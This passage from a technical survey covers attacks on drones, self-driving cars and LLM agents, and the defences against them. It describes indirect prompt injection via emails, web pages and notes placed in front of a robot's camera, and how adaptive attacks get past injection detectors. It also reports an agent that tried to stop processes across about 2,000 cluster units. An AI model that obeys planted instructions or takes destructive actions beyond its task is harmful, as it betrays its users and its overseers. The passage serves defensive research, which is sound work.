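Acting at once is clearly safer here, but false alarms then waste flight time. With the earlier detector setting that gave a false alarm every 200 seconds, hovering for 47 seconds after each one would take up about 19% of the flight. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) found in simulations that changing the alarm threshold over time reduced losses, especially when the possible damage varied. A drone could accept more false alarms near a forbidden zone and fewer over empty fields.

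An attacker can also provoke the response. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service Flooding* (2026) models cars that receive traffic-light timings by radio. After half a second without a valid message and a one-second handover, a car either makes a controlled stop or continues with a simpler form of cruise control. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at the study's three metres per second squared would stop about six seconds after the last valid message. The attacker only has to flood the radio channel and doesn't need to falsify any messages. Even without an attack, cars sometimes lost the messages for long enough to trigger the same response.

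| Response | Delay after the alarm | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker gains by provoking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to other sensors | A few readings | Small delay if the diagnosis is good | Forces the drone onto weaker sensors |
| Hover | Almost none | Lost time and battery | Keeps the drone in place |
| Land | Almost none | Usually the whole mission | May capture the drone |
| Wait for the operator | About 47 s in the example | A minute of attention and some wrong verdicts | Occupies the operator while the drone drifts |

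The drone should automatically take steps that are quick to reverse, such as disconnecting the receiver and hovering, but ask the operator before landing or abandoning the mission. If the operator does not answer in time, the drone should carry out the prepared fallback. It should also limit how many times it hovers in one place, or an attacker could trigger alarms until the battery runs out.

### Trusting the input again

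DeLorean returns to normal operation once its detector stops reporting an attack. An attacker can exploit this by pausing. In RAIL's tests, which used five-second bursts, a drone that restored the receiver after 10 quiet seconds would be using it again when each new burst began. Waiting more than 25 seconds would cover the gaps between bursts, but the attacker could make them longer. *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022) presents a recovery controller for attacks on a drone's motors, but leaves to future work the problem of estimating when an attack has stopped.

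The absence of an alarm is especially weak evidence of safety after a stealthy attack, which may never have triggered the detector. The drone should therefore keep the receiver disconnected until the receiver's reported position agrees with one from an independent source, such as an operator who has located the drone from the camera picture. Meanwhile, the drone should record the receiver's readings without acting on them and compare them with the camera picture over several hundred metres of flight, because a single match could be a coincidence or a deliberate pause in the attack. After the receiver is reconnected, the planner should replan from the confirmed position and schedule the next location check sooner than usual.

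## Testing the threat model and the defence across layers

The planner takes as given how far a hidden attack can move the drone, whether the camera picture is genuine, and how often the operator judges the picture correctly. These facts come from other layers, and engineers usually establish them separately, with different models. CPS-VO's poster on Pajic's project, for example, shows a mission planner, a tactical planner and a low-level controller stacked above the vehicle, with long-horizon models at the top and short-horizon ones lower down. A result from one layer can mislead the designer of the next, because later stages may cancel an error or make it worse.

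### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

A driverless car's detector looks for objects in each camera frame. A tracker links the detections over time and keeps an object on its list for a while if the detector misses it. Suppose an attack makes the detector miss a stop sign in 90% of frames, and the tracker drops an object only after ten consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the chance that a given ten consecutive frames are all misses is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

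The result depends heavily on the tracker's setting. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list three settings in use: five misses in the driving software Autoware.AI, six in Baidu's Apollo and 40 in a research tracker. With independent misses, the chance of losing the sign in a given run of frames would be:

| Misses per frame | 5 in a row | 6 in a row | 10 in a row | 40 in a row |
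|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 12% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 59% | 53% | 35% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 89% | 82% | 45% |

A longer approach gives the attack more chances. Over 20 frames, the probability of at least one run of ten consecutive misses is already 70%. But a tracker that has dropped the sign can pick it up again after three or four detections, so the outcome depends on whether it is tracking the sign when the car must start to brake.

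Misses are probably not independent, because the scene, light and viewing angle barely change between consecutive frames. One miss therefore makes the next more likely, and long runs of misses are more common than the table suggests. The miss rate also varies with distance. If all the misses occur while the sign is far away, the car may still detect it in time to stop. The same 90% average could therefore mean almost no effect on the car or a nearly certain one.

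Planning can also enlarge a small error. Suppose a drone can pass a tower on either side, and the two routes differ in length by two metres. A false shift of three metres can make the planner send the drone around the other side, far from its original path. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem in cars that use their position to locate the relevant traffic light in the picture. A false position can make such a car select the wrong light. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* and warn that sensor fusion and trajectory planning can amplify errors in perception, an effect that static benchmarks rarely capture.

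### Stop signs, from the detector to the brakes

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much attacks on a detector affect braking. They printed stop signs altered by three published methods and filmed them from the roadway at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They then calculated how often four detectors recognised the signs in each of nine distance bands, using at least 400 frames per band. They fed these rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a planner and a controller, and ran each case ten times at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

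The attacks fooled the detectors in about 45% of cases on average, and the best did so in 71%. Yet none of them made the car run the sign in conditions where it stopped for an unaltered one. The figures for the attack with the 71% average show why:

| Distance to the sign | Detector misses unaltered sign | Detector misses altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 42% |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10% |
| 10–15 m | 29% | 24% |
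| 15–20 m | 69% | 65% |
| 20–45 m | 100% | 100% |

This detector never detected an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away. Averaged over the nine bands in the same way, the unaltered sign has a "success rate" of 66%, so the attack added only about five percentage points. The attack reduced detection only within ten metres, roughly the distance a car at 25 miles per hour needs to stop under hard braking.

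The group then redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car still has to decide whether to stop, which raised violations by about 70 percentage points on average. In a further test at 35 miles per hour with different trackers and braking forces, the redesigned attack made the car run the sign in 98% of trials, compared with 18% for the original. The original attack succeeded in up to half of the trials when the car braked gently, because gentle braking has to begin farther from the sign.

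A tracker is therefore a useful defence only if the attacker does not plan for it. The zeros for the original attacks are also uncertain, because ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26%. In addition, the simulator dropped detections independently within each band, so it left out the clustering of missed detections that could defeat a tracker.

Few researchers test how an attack changes the vehicle's behaviour. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers containing 63 attacks and defences, and found whole-system tests for only 16 of the 63 (25%). For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied kind, the share was 7.4%. An earlier review had found such tests in every paper on drone attacks, probably because researchers naturally measure a drone attack by where the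 drone goes. Only three of eight papers on defences tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence.

Their review also shows how quickly new attacks can undermine a reassuring result. In 2017, one of the 53 papers argued that altered images posed no real danger to object detection in driverless cars. The next year, two papers demonstrated physical attacks on such detectors.

### Cars on the market

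Attacks on research models may also fail against commercial products. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three published attacks that hide traffic signs from recognition systems on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They tried the attacks on two kinds of sign, using two research models to generate the altered signs. The cars could handle 30 of the resulting combinations, and the team drove each three times. The attacks worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against research models that the attacker had not seen.

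Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car, which failed completely against them. The other functions resisted every attack. The average therefore describes individual products poorly, and a fleet operator would need a result for the model it uses.

The team suggests that memory explains part of the gap. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had passed its location. This makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake, because a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a faking attack only has to succeed once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, it hides a sign with probability *p*ⁿ and fakes one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 5, these probabilities are about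 3% and 97%.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the car without it resisted every attack on its stop-sign function and the car that failed had it. The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at five miles per hour on a rooftop car park in bright sun, which gave each car about 22 seconds to notice a sign from 50 metres away. At 25 miles per hour, each car would have had four or five seconds.

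### Newer sensors and planners

Results can depend just as strongly on which model of sensor is tested. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could make a lidar register a chosen pattern of false points, and had relied almost entirely on a single older model. Of the nine, the assumption held only for that model. Newer lidars vary the timing of their laser pulses or give them a recognisable signature, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting each pulse. But Sato and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't depend on this prediction and can remove real objects from the lidar's view.

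*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks remain effective against lidars that use timing signatures, and proposes a defence built into the sensor chip. The defence assumes an attacker who may know the design but cannot predict the random values chosen for each pulse. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) show that false lidar points can shift a vehicle's estimated position even in cities and buildings, where plentiful landmarks had often defeated earlier attacks. Their countermeasure compares the lidar's estimate with data from inertial sensors, which the attacker's laser does not affect.

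A defence that has survived only a weak attacker has not been seriously tested, because what the attacker is allowed to do can change a result as much as the hardware does. In *Off the Rails* (2026), one driving planner lost at most 3.3% of its score when attacked with patches placed in the scene, but its performance fell substantially when the attacker could change the image data directly. The paper attributes the small loss to the limits of that kind of patch, not to the planner's robustness.

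The measure of success should also match the threat. *Beyond Crash* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the vehicle reaches an area the attacker chose. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compares three driving programs using driving measures such as completed routes and lane violations. For the drone, the equivalent measure is whether it enters a forbidden zone, and its receiver accepting a false signal is only an intermediate result.

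### The coverage requirement

A planner's guarantee can survive the step from physics to grid if the planning model leaves nothing out. Let *x* be the drone's physical state and *a* its next move. Let *T*(*x*, *a*) be the set of all states in which the drone could be after that move, given any attack that raises no alarm or that acts before the drone has responded to one. Let *c*(*x*) be the grid cell that contains *x*, and let β(*a*), as before, be the list of distortions available to the planner's attacker. The requirement is:

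for every *x*, every *a* and every *x*′ in *T*(*x*, *a*), some move in β(*a*) leads from *c*(*x*) to *c*(*x*′).

Every attack possible at the lower layer then has a counterpart in the planning model. If this holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, because each step starts in a cell the model has already included. The drone's true path therefore stays within the reachable set. A route that is safe against the model's attacker is also safe against the real one, provided the model also checks the ground between cells.

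The model's attacker must be at least as strong as the real one, because a missing attack can make the guarantee false. For the same reason, the model must not overestimate the chance that a location check succeeds. Specialists in verification call such a model an over-approximation. Making the attacker too strong leads to extra detours and interruptions.

### The 45-degree attacker

On square cells, the attacker in Elfar and colleagues' model can push the drone sideways as fast as it flies forward, which puts it 45 degrees off course.

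Suppose the drone flies forward at 10 metres per second and an undetected attack can push it sideways at no more than two. The true limit on its angle of drift is then arctan(2/10), or about 11 degrees. The model is safe in this respect because it covers every such drift, but it assumes an attacker five times too strong. If a forbidden zone lies 150 metres to the side, the model's attacker can push the drone into it in 15 seconds, while a real one would need 75. The planner would therefore request checks about five times as often as necessary.

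The grid causes this excess. A cell gives only the drone's approximate position, and a drone near the edge of a 50-metre column can enter the next one by drifting a single metre. The model must allow that crossing at every step, even though a real drone that had just crossed would need several more steps to cross another column. Cells 50 metres long and 10 metres wide would solve the problem. The drone covers 50 metres in five seconds and drifts at most 10 metres in that time, so one column per step would match the true limit, but the grid would need five times as many cells.

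Being too strong sideways does not make up for gaps in other directions:

| What a real attack might do | Planner's attacker | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Push the drone sideways at up to 2 m/s | Up to 10 m/s | Yes, with a large margin |
| Push it sideways faster until an alarm stops the attack | Up to 10 m/s | Yes, up to that speed |
| Slow it down or speed it up | No such move | No |
| Change its height | The grid has no height | No |
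| Falsify the camera picture as well | Picture assumed genuine | No |

If an attacker can slow the drone by two metres per second, the drone falls 10 metres further behind at each step and is a whole row behind after five steps. The planner's reachable set does not include these positions. Leaving out attacks on height matters too, as the Hornet Mini's dive showed. A designer could add moves for these attacks, or show that another sensor, such as an altimeter that takes priority over the satellite receiver, rules them out.

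Field evidence gives good reason to consider the missing directions. In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) report from field experiments and simulations that they could move consumer drones in any direction with high accuracy. A designer who relies on the anomaly detector to catch larger deviations has to show that it does so on the drone in question.

The narrower cells also leave less margin for the distance the drone drifts before it responds to an attack. Suppose an attack pushes the drone sideways at three metres per second and the alarm sounds after five seconds. The drone has already moved 15 metres. The old model allows for 50 metres in that time, but the new one allows for only 10. Tests should therefore measure the largest displacement before the drone's response takes effect, including in attacks that the detector eventually catches.

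### Measuring the drift limit

The limit of two metres per second is an assumption, and the true value depends on the detector. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) describes simulations in which the built-in check of PX4, a widely used drone autopilot, raised no alarm while the estimated position moved away from the true one. A designer therefore cannot assume that a standard autopilot's check enforces the limit in the planning model.

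A detector built for the purpose can do far better. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* reports that one such detector caught one run in ten at drifts of 0.25 and 0.5 centimetres per second, and all ten at one centimetre per second, a speed at which a drone would take more than four hours to drift 150 metres. The detector's threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of attack-free runs. But it analysed recorded data rather than protecting a drone in flight. Ten detections in ten runs are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%, so the result is too uncertain for a planner that treats the limit as absolute.

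Calculation can supplement the measurements, but it relies on its own simplifications. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) derives a bound on the residual from the largest estimation error and the largest disturbance to the satellite reading. The estimator in that analysis tracks only position and velocity, and its equations leave out some of the effects of the aircraft's tilting and turning. Flight tests should therefore include sharp turns and strong wind. They should also include flights without an attack for comparison, because slow spoofing resembles natural drift, as *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* points out.

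### Simulation, hardware, flight and people

Gathering all this evidence takes more than one kind of test. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the drone's real flight computer runs as usual while a simulator supplies its sensor data and calculates how the aircraft would move.

| Test | What is real | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Some or all of the software | Trying thousands of attacks, including fatal ones | Omits any effect nobody modelled |
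| Hardware-in-the-loop | Flight computer and its software | Timing, alarms and overload | Motion and scenery are still artificial |
| Field test | Aircraft, weather and sensors | Checking the models | Few runs, in few conditions |
| Human trial | The operator | Success and speed of checks | People know they are in a study |

Shen and colleagues prefer to test mainly in simulation and use real vehicles to check it, because a driverless research car can cost $250,000 and most of the attacks are meant to cause accidents. They found that attack results in an industry-grade simulator correlated closely with physical results. This supports using simulation for the camera attacks they examined, but it is little evidence of how a satellite receiver would respond to a counterfeit radio signal. They also used their test platform, PASS, to run a stop-sign attack in 45 combinations of speed, weather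 and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole car.

The *MetAdv* platform (2025) combines simulated, hardware-in-the-loop and vehicle tests, and includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the gap between effects on the detector and effects on the vehicle as a reason to run attacks on physical platforms with the whole control loop active. Small platforms make these tests affordable, but a model car has a much shorter braking distance than a full-sized one.

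Broadcasting false satellite signals outdoors generally requires official permission, so teams testing drones often insert false data in software, as Dash and colleagues did in their recovery tests. This is a fair test of the estimator and the recovery program, but it bypasses the receiver. It can't show whether the receiver would have rejected the false signal, or what odd readings it would have produced while switching to it. Teams can test the receiver without an outdoor broadcast by using a shielded room or sending the signal through a cable to the antenna socket.

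Testers also have to search for bad cases in simulation, because random trials tend to miss them. In the earlier example with three possible sideways shifts per step, one attack sequence in 81 takes the drone to the eastern edge after four steps. A tester who picked sequences at random would need about 240 flights for a 95% chance of trying it at least once. With eight steps, the tester would need nearly 20,000. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) starts with an attack-free flight and records each drone's path and its smallest distance to an obstacle. Testers can use such a record to direct the search toward flights that already have little room for error.

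Human trials should come after the technical tests and use their results. The attacks that pass the detector are mostly slow ones, which operators may also find harder to see. If the detector catches 90% of attacks and operators recognise 78%, only 2.2% would get past both, assuming the misses are independent. If operators recognise only half of the attacks that the detector misses, 5% would get through. A trial in the RESCHU-SA testbed could therefore replay the drifts that the onboard detector missed, without warning the operator.

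### A test plan

Each layer's tests should use the attacks that survived the layer below, and should produce the figure that the layer above relies on:

| Layer | Evidence due | Result that invalidates the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | False readings that realistic equipment can cause in this receiver | A reading outside the threat model |
| Estimator and detector | Largest displacement in every direction before the drone responds, with a margin for statistical error | More displacement than the planner allows |
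| Control and flight | Flights in wind and sharp turns that confirm the calculated displacement | The drone leaves the predicted area |
| Planning | Proof that every displacement has a matching attacker move | A displacement without one |
| Camera and map | Evidence that an attacker who controls the position cannot also alter these | One attack that changes both |
| Operator | Success rates and answer times for undetected drifts, without hints and at a normal workload | A success rate below the planner's figure |
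| Response | Trials with false alarms, repeated attacks and no answer | A fallback that needs the false input |
| Whole system | Missions against an attacker who knows the defences, and missions without an attack | More losses than the guarantee permits |

Whole-system trials can expose a serious mistake, but they cannot confirm the guarantee precisely. Suppose the guarantee is a 94% chance of arrival under attack. Three losses in 50 missions would match that figure exactly, but would also be compatible with a true arrival rate of about 83%. Most of the evidence for the 94% therefore has to come from testing the individual layers.

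The evidence also goes out of date. A software update that makes the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms raises the drift limit, which can break the coverage requirement even if the planner hasn't changed. A new camera or map can also change the operator's success rate. The designer should record which figures depend on each component and repeat the tests behind those figures when the component changes.

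### What the standards require

For road vehicles, the main legal requirement is United Nations Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to assess risks to the vehicle's individual parts and to the interactions between them, and to test their security measures before approval. Its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages. Under the international standard ISO/SAE 21434, which describes the engineering work, manufacturers identify what an attacker could damage, rate how feasible each attack is, set security goals and then validate those goals on the complete vehicle, so testing the detector alone would not be enough.

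In aviation, DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe) sets out the corresponding process. It links security to the safety assessment that an aircraft already needs, so the importance of an attack depends on what it could do to the flight. A companion document, DO-356A, calls for refutation testing, in which testers try to prove that the protection fails. European certification rules for large aeroplanes require protection against deliberate electronic interference with aircraft systems, which includes forged data but not jamming. These rules do not automatically apply to a small drone, but its designer can follow the same process.

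These documents all specify a process and the evidence it must produce, but none sets a maximum hidden drift or a minimum success rate for an operator's location check. The manufacturer has to propose these figures and defend them to the approving authority.

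## Agents and robots that plan with language models

A language model can act as the planner. Given a request in ordinary words and a list of tools, such as searching an inbox or making a payment, it picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next one until the task is finished. A program built this way is called an agent. Its loop resembles the drone's cycle of measuring, planning and acting, but most of its inputs are text. A language model has no firm boundary between information and instructions in that text.

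### Text that acts as an instruction

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction where the agent will come across it during a task, such as in an email, on a web page or on a sign in front of a robot's camera. The model may then follow it as if it came from the user. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found real websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

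A drone's planner has to allow for false measurements, and a language-model agent has to allow for false text, such as an invoice that states the wrong amount. The agent must also decide whether a text has any authority to direct it. An email saying that a supplier has changed banks may be true, but its sender has no right to decide where the user's money goes. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes prompt injection as a failure to enforce consistent lines of authority across inputs from different sources.

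The agent also has no equivalent of the drone's anomaly detector, because nothing can predict the next email, and a single sentence can replace the agent's whole goal. One alternative is to limit what outside text can affect, regardless of its content.

### Labels for the origin of data

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets this limit with information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s that labels data and carries the labels along as a program uses the data. The team, mostly from Microsoft, uses two kinds of label.

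An integrity label marks data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both kinds is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). A confidentiality label lists the people allowed to read the data, and only people on both lists may read anything derived from two sources. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

The agent's context, meaning everything the planning model has read so far, also has a label. Once the model reads an untrusted email, its context and every later decision are untrusted, even if the email is harmless. The label is a deliberately cautious over-approximation, like the drone's reachable set.

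Before each tool call, a program outside the language model compares the labels with a policy. Searches and other calls without lasting consequences always go ahead. For the rest there are two policies:

- *Trusted action* allows the call if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and the important details, such as the payee, are also trusted.
- *Permitted flow* allows the agent to send data if every recipient is already entitled to read it.

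Payments and other consequential actions must satisfy the first condition, while messages can satisfy either. If a call fails the check, the system blocks it or asks a person.

Under these rules, an agent that read its own inbox would soon need permission for everything. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents FIDES, a planner that avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. To get a fact from the text, it can query a second, isolated language model, whose answer is stored in another variable.

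If the labels and policies are right, untrusted text cannot cause a consequential action unless a person allows it. The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, so it doesn't cover a malicious instruction in a tool's description or a model that misunderstands the task.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose a user tells an email agent to pay today's invoice from the plumber, using the saved account details, and then send the receipt to the accountant. The policy requires every payment to have a trusted payee and a trusted amount. The table compares three agents. One asks about every consequential action. The other two check labels, but one of them reads the invoice while the other keeps it in a variable.

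| Step | Asks every time | Labels, invoice read | Labels, invoice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the email | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| Get the amount | No approval | No approval, but the context becomes untrusted | No approval |
| Look up the saved account | No approval | No approval | No approval |
| Make the payment | **Approval** | **Approval** | **Approval**, because the amount is untrusted |
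| Send the receipt | **Approval** | **Approval**, unless the accountant may already read it | No approval |

Hiding the invoice saves one approval because the decision to email the accountant still depends only on the user's request. If the user had also stated the amount, the agent would need no approval.

If the invoice contains a planted line giving new bank details, that line can affect only the amount that the isolated model extracts, because the planning model never receives it and the payee comes from the saved records. The user sees the amount before the money is sent. But an inflated invoice with no planted instruction is handled the same way. The labels show only that the amount came from an email, so the user still has to know whether it is correct.

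### Planning to need fewer approvals

FIDES enforces the policies, but its planning model is not given them, so the model may open an email unnecessarily and make its context untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES that plans around the policies. Its tool descriptions include them, and it must write a plan before opening a variable. It is instructed to carry out consequential actions first and leave untrusted text until last.

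When Prudentia has to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text, which relabels it as trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. The agent is instructed to skip the endorsement if it expects at most one consequential action to follow.

Endorsement carries the same risk as a location check that confirms a false position. If the user overlooks a planted eleventh job, the agent can carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues count each endorsement or approval as one intervention, although a mistaken endorsement can let through many actions and a mistaken approval only one.

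They define autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while preserving security. In the experiments they measure it indirectly, with two metrics. Let *v* be the number of human interventions a task needs. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the sum of *v* over all the tasks the agent completes. *TCR@k* is the share of all tasks it completes with *v* no greater than *k*, so TCR@0 is the share it completes without human intervention.

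The main test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work. These are the averages over five runs with GPT-5, the newest model in the study:

| Agent | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | Human-in-the-loop load | Tasks completed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
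| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

The basic agent's load equals the number of consequential actions it took, so it can be used to roughly estimate the fraction in the definition. Labels alone removed the need for 11.6 of the 52.0 approvals, or 22%. Prudentia removed the need for about 86%, if its completed tasks involved a similar number of consequential actions.

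Earlier studies found that such rules cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues object that those studies compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that were free to do anything. In their results, Prudentia working alone completed about as many tasks as the basic agent with unlimited approvals.

The benefit depends on the model. With o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, Prudentia had about half the load of FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks. With the older GPT-4o, it had a higher load than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8) and completed fewer tasks alone (42.5% against 50.3%). So the paper's claim that Prudentia consistently reduces the load compared with every alternative holds only for the reasoning models. Planning also costs more. With GPT-4o, the average task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents, depending on the type of task, compared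 with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels.

A second benchmark, WASP, plants instructions in simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. These instructions diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the hidden text. FIDES would do about as well here, so the result is evidence more for hiding untrusted text than for Prudentia's planning.

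No users took part in either test. For AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed when nobody was attacking and assumed a person would stop any action caused by an injection.

### What people approve

That assumption is optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same product. In its own survey, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users of Claude Code also reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests they examine a plan for a whole task more closely than a single permission request.

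Experiments with unsafe requests are more informative. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) collected 960 decisions from 80 volunteers. Half of the decisions were about requests that broke a rule the user had set. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) recorded decisions about actions that went beyond the task.

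| Unsafe request | Approved |
|---|---|
| Dangerous command (Anthropic) | 86.4% |
| Rule-breaking action, ordinary prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 55.0% |
| Rule-breaking action, history and consequence shown (Hossain and colleagues) | 24.2% |
| Action beyond the task (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*) | 40.3% |

Testers in Anthropic's study caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no work of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, all three experiments found that people let through a large share of unsafe requests.

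Hossain and colleagues show why a careful person can miss an attack. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the report contains the raw rows.

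Four groups of 20 people decided whether to approve requests. The first three groups received increasing amounts of information, and unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with a short description to 43.3% with the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% with the user's original rule and a full log. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, arranged around the consequence of the action, and approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. This last improvement is uncertain because the interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. Most of the reduction came from supplying the missing facts, which also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approvals of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%.

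Information-flow labels could supply some of those facts automatically. For the plumber's invoice, the request could read "Pay £180 to the saved account; the amount comes from an email". Having users write rules in advance looks less promising. In the first randomised sample of *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approvals given during the task, although the rule-writing group had only 16 people.

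Prudentia's guarantee is therefore strong for actions that pass the policy check and much weaker for those that reach a person. Cutting requests from 52 to 7 should let users give each one more attention. But attacks would still be rare among the seven, and users may tend to miss them, as the drone operator did.

### Fixed rules and learned detectors

A learned detector is a model trained to recognise injected text or dangerous actions. It needs no labels on the data and can judge situations that no rule anticipated. Claude Code's automatic check is one example. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%.

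Detectors appear much less effective against attackers who study them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. *PISmith* (2026) found that, averaged over 13 benchmarks, no defence it tested was both robust to attack and fully useful when there was no attack. According to *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026), a detector that is itself a language model has the same weakness it is meant to guard against. The same paper notes that discarding a whole 50-page financial report because of one planted sentence leaves the user with nothing.

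Newer results are better but leave this problem open. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automatic check on. But the attackers developed their attacks against an older model, so they had not adapted to the defence. With the check off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the test shows little about how much the check helps. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research designed attacks to find gaps in the check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

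A miss rate of 7% is tolerable for edits that the user can undo but far too high for payments. Fixed rules suit payments, deletions and the sharing of private data, where a designer can state in advance what has to be trusted. They don't protect against an agent that makes a bad decision without being attacked. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of its computing cluster, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An integrity label would have permitted this if the agent had read only trusted text, but the detector stopped it. An agent that can do serious damage therefore needs both fixed rules and a detector.

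Many current products use a simpler fixed rule, under which the agent acts freely inside a closed workspace and asks for permission only when an action would cross its boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and the sandboxed version of Claude Code among these products. The rule is easy to enforce and reduces interruptions. But it depends only on where an action takes effect, not on what prompted it, so an injected instruction can still do damage inside the workspace.

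### Robots that read signs

Some robots now plan with vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, so an attacker can deliver a prompt injection on paper. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a table where a robot arm was to sort fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. They placed one of 20 misleading notes on the table and asked three models for a plan. They also tested three defences: an instruction to ignore any text in the scene, a second call to the model to check the plan, and software that masked all text in the picture.

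| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model mentioned the note | 35.1% | 52.1% | 24.2% |
| Model obeyed, when it mentioned the note | 76.7% | 56.4% | 20.7% |
| Attack succeeded | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Succeeded despite the instruction | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Succeeded despite the second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
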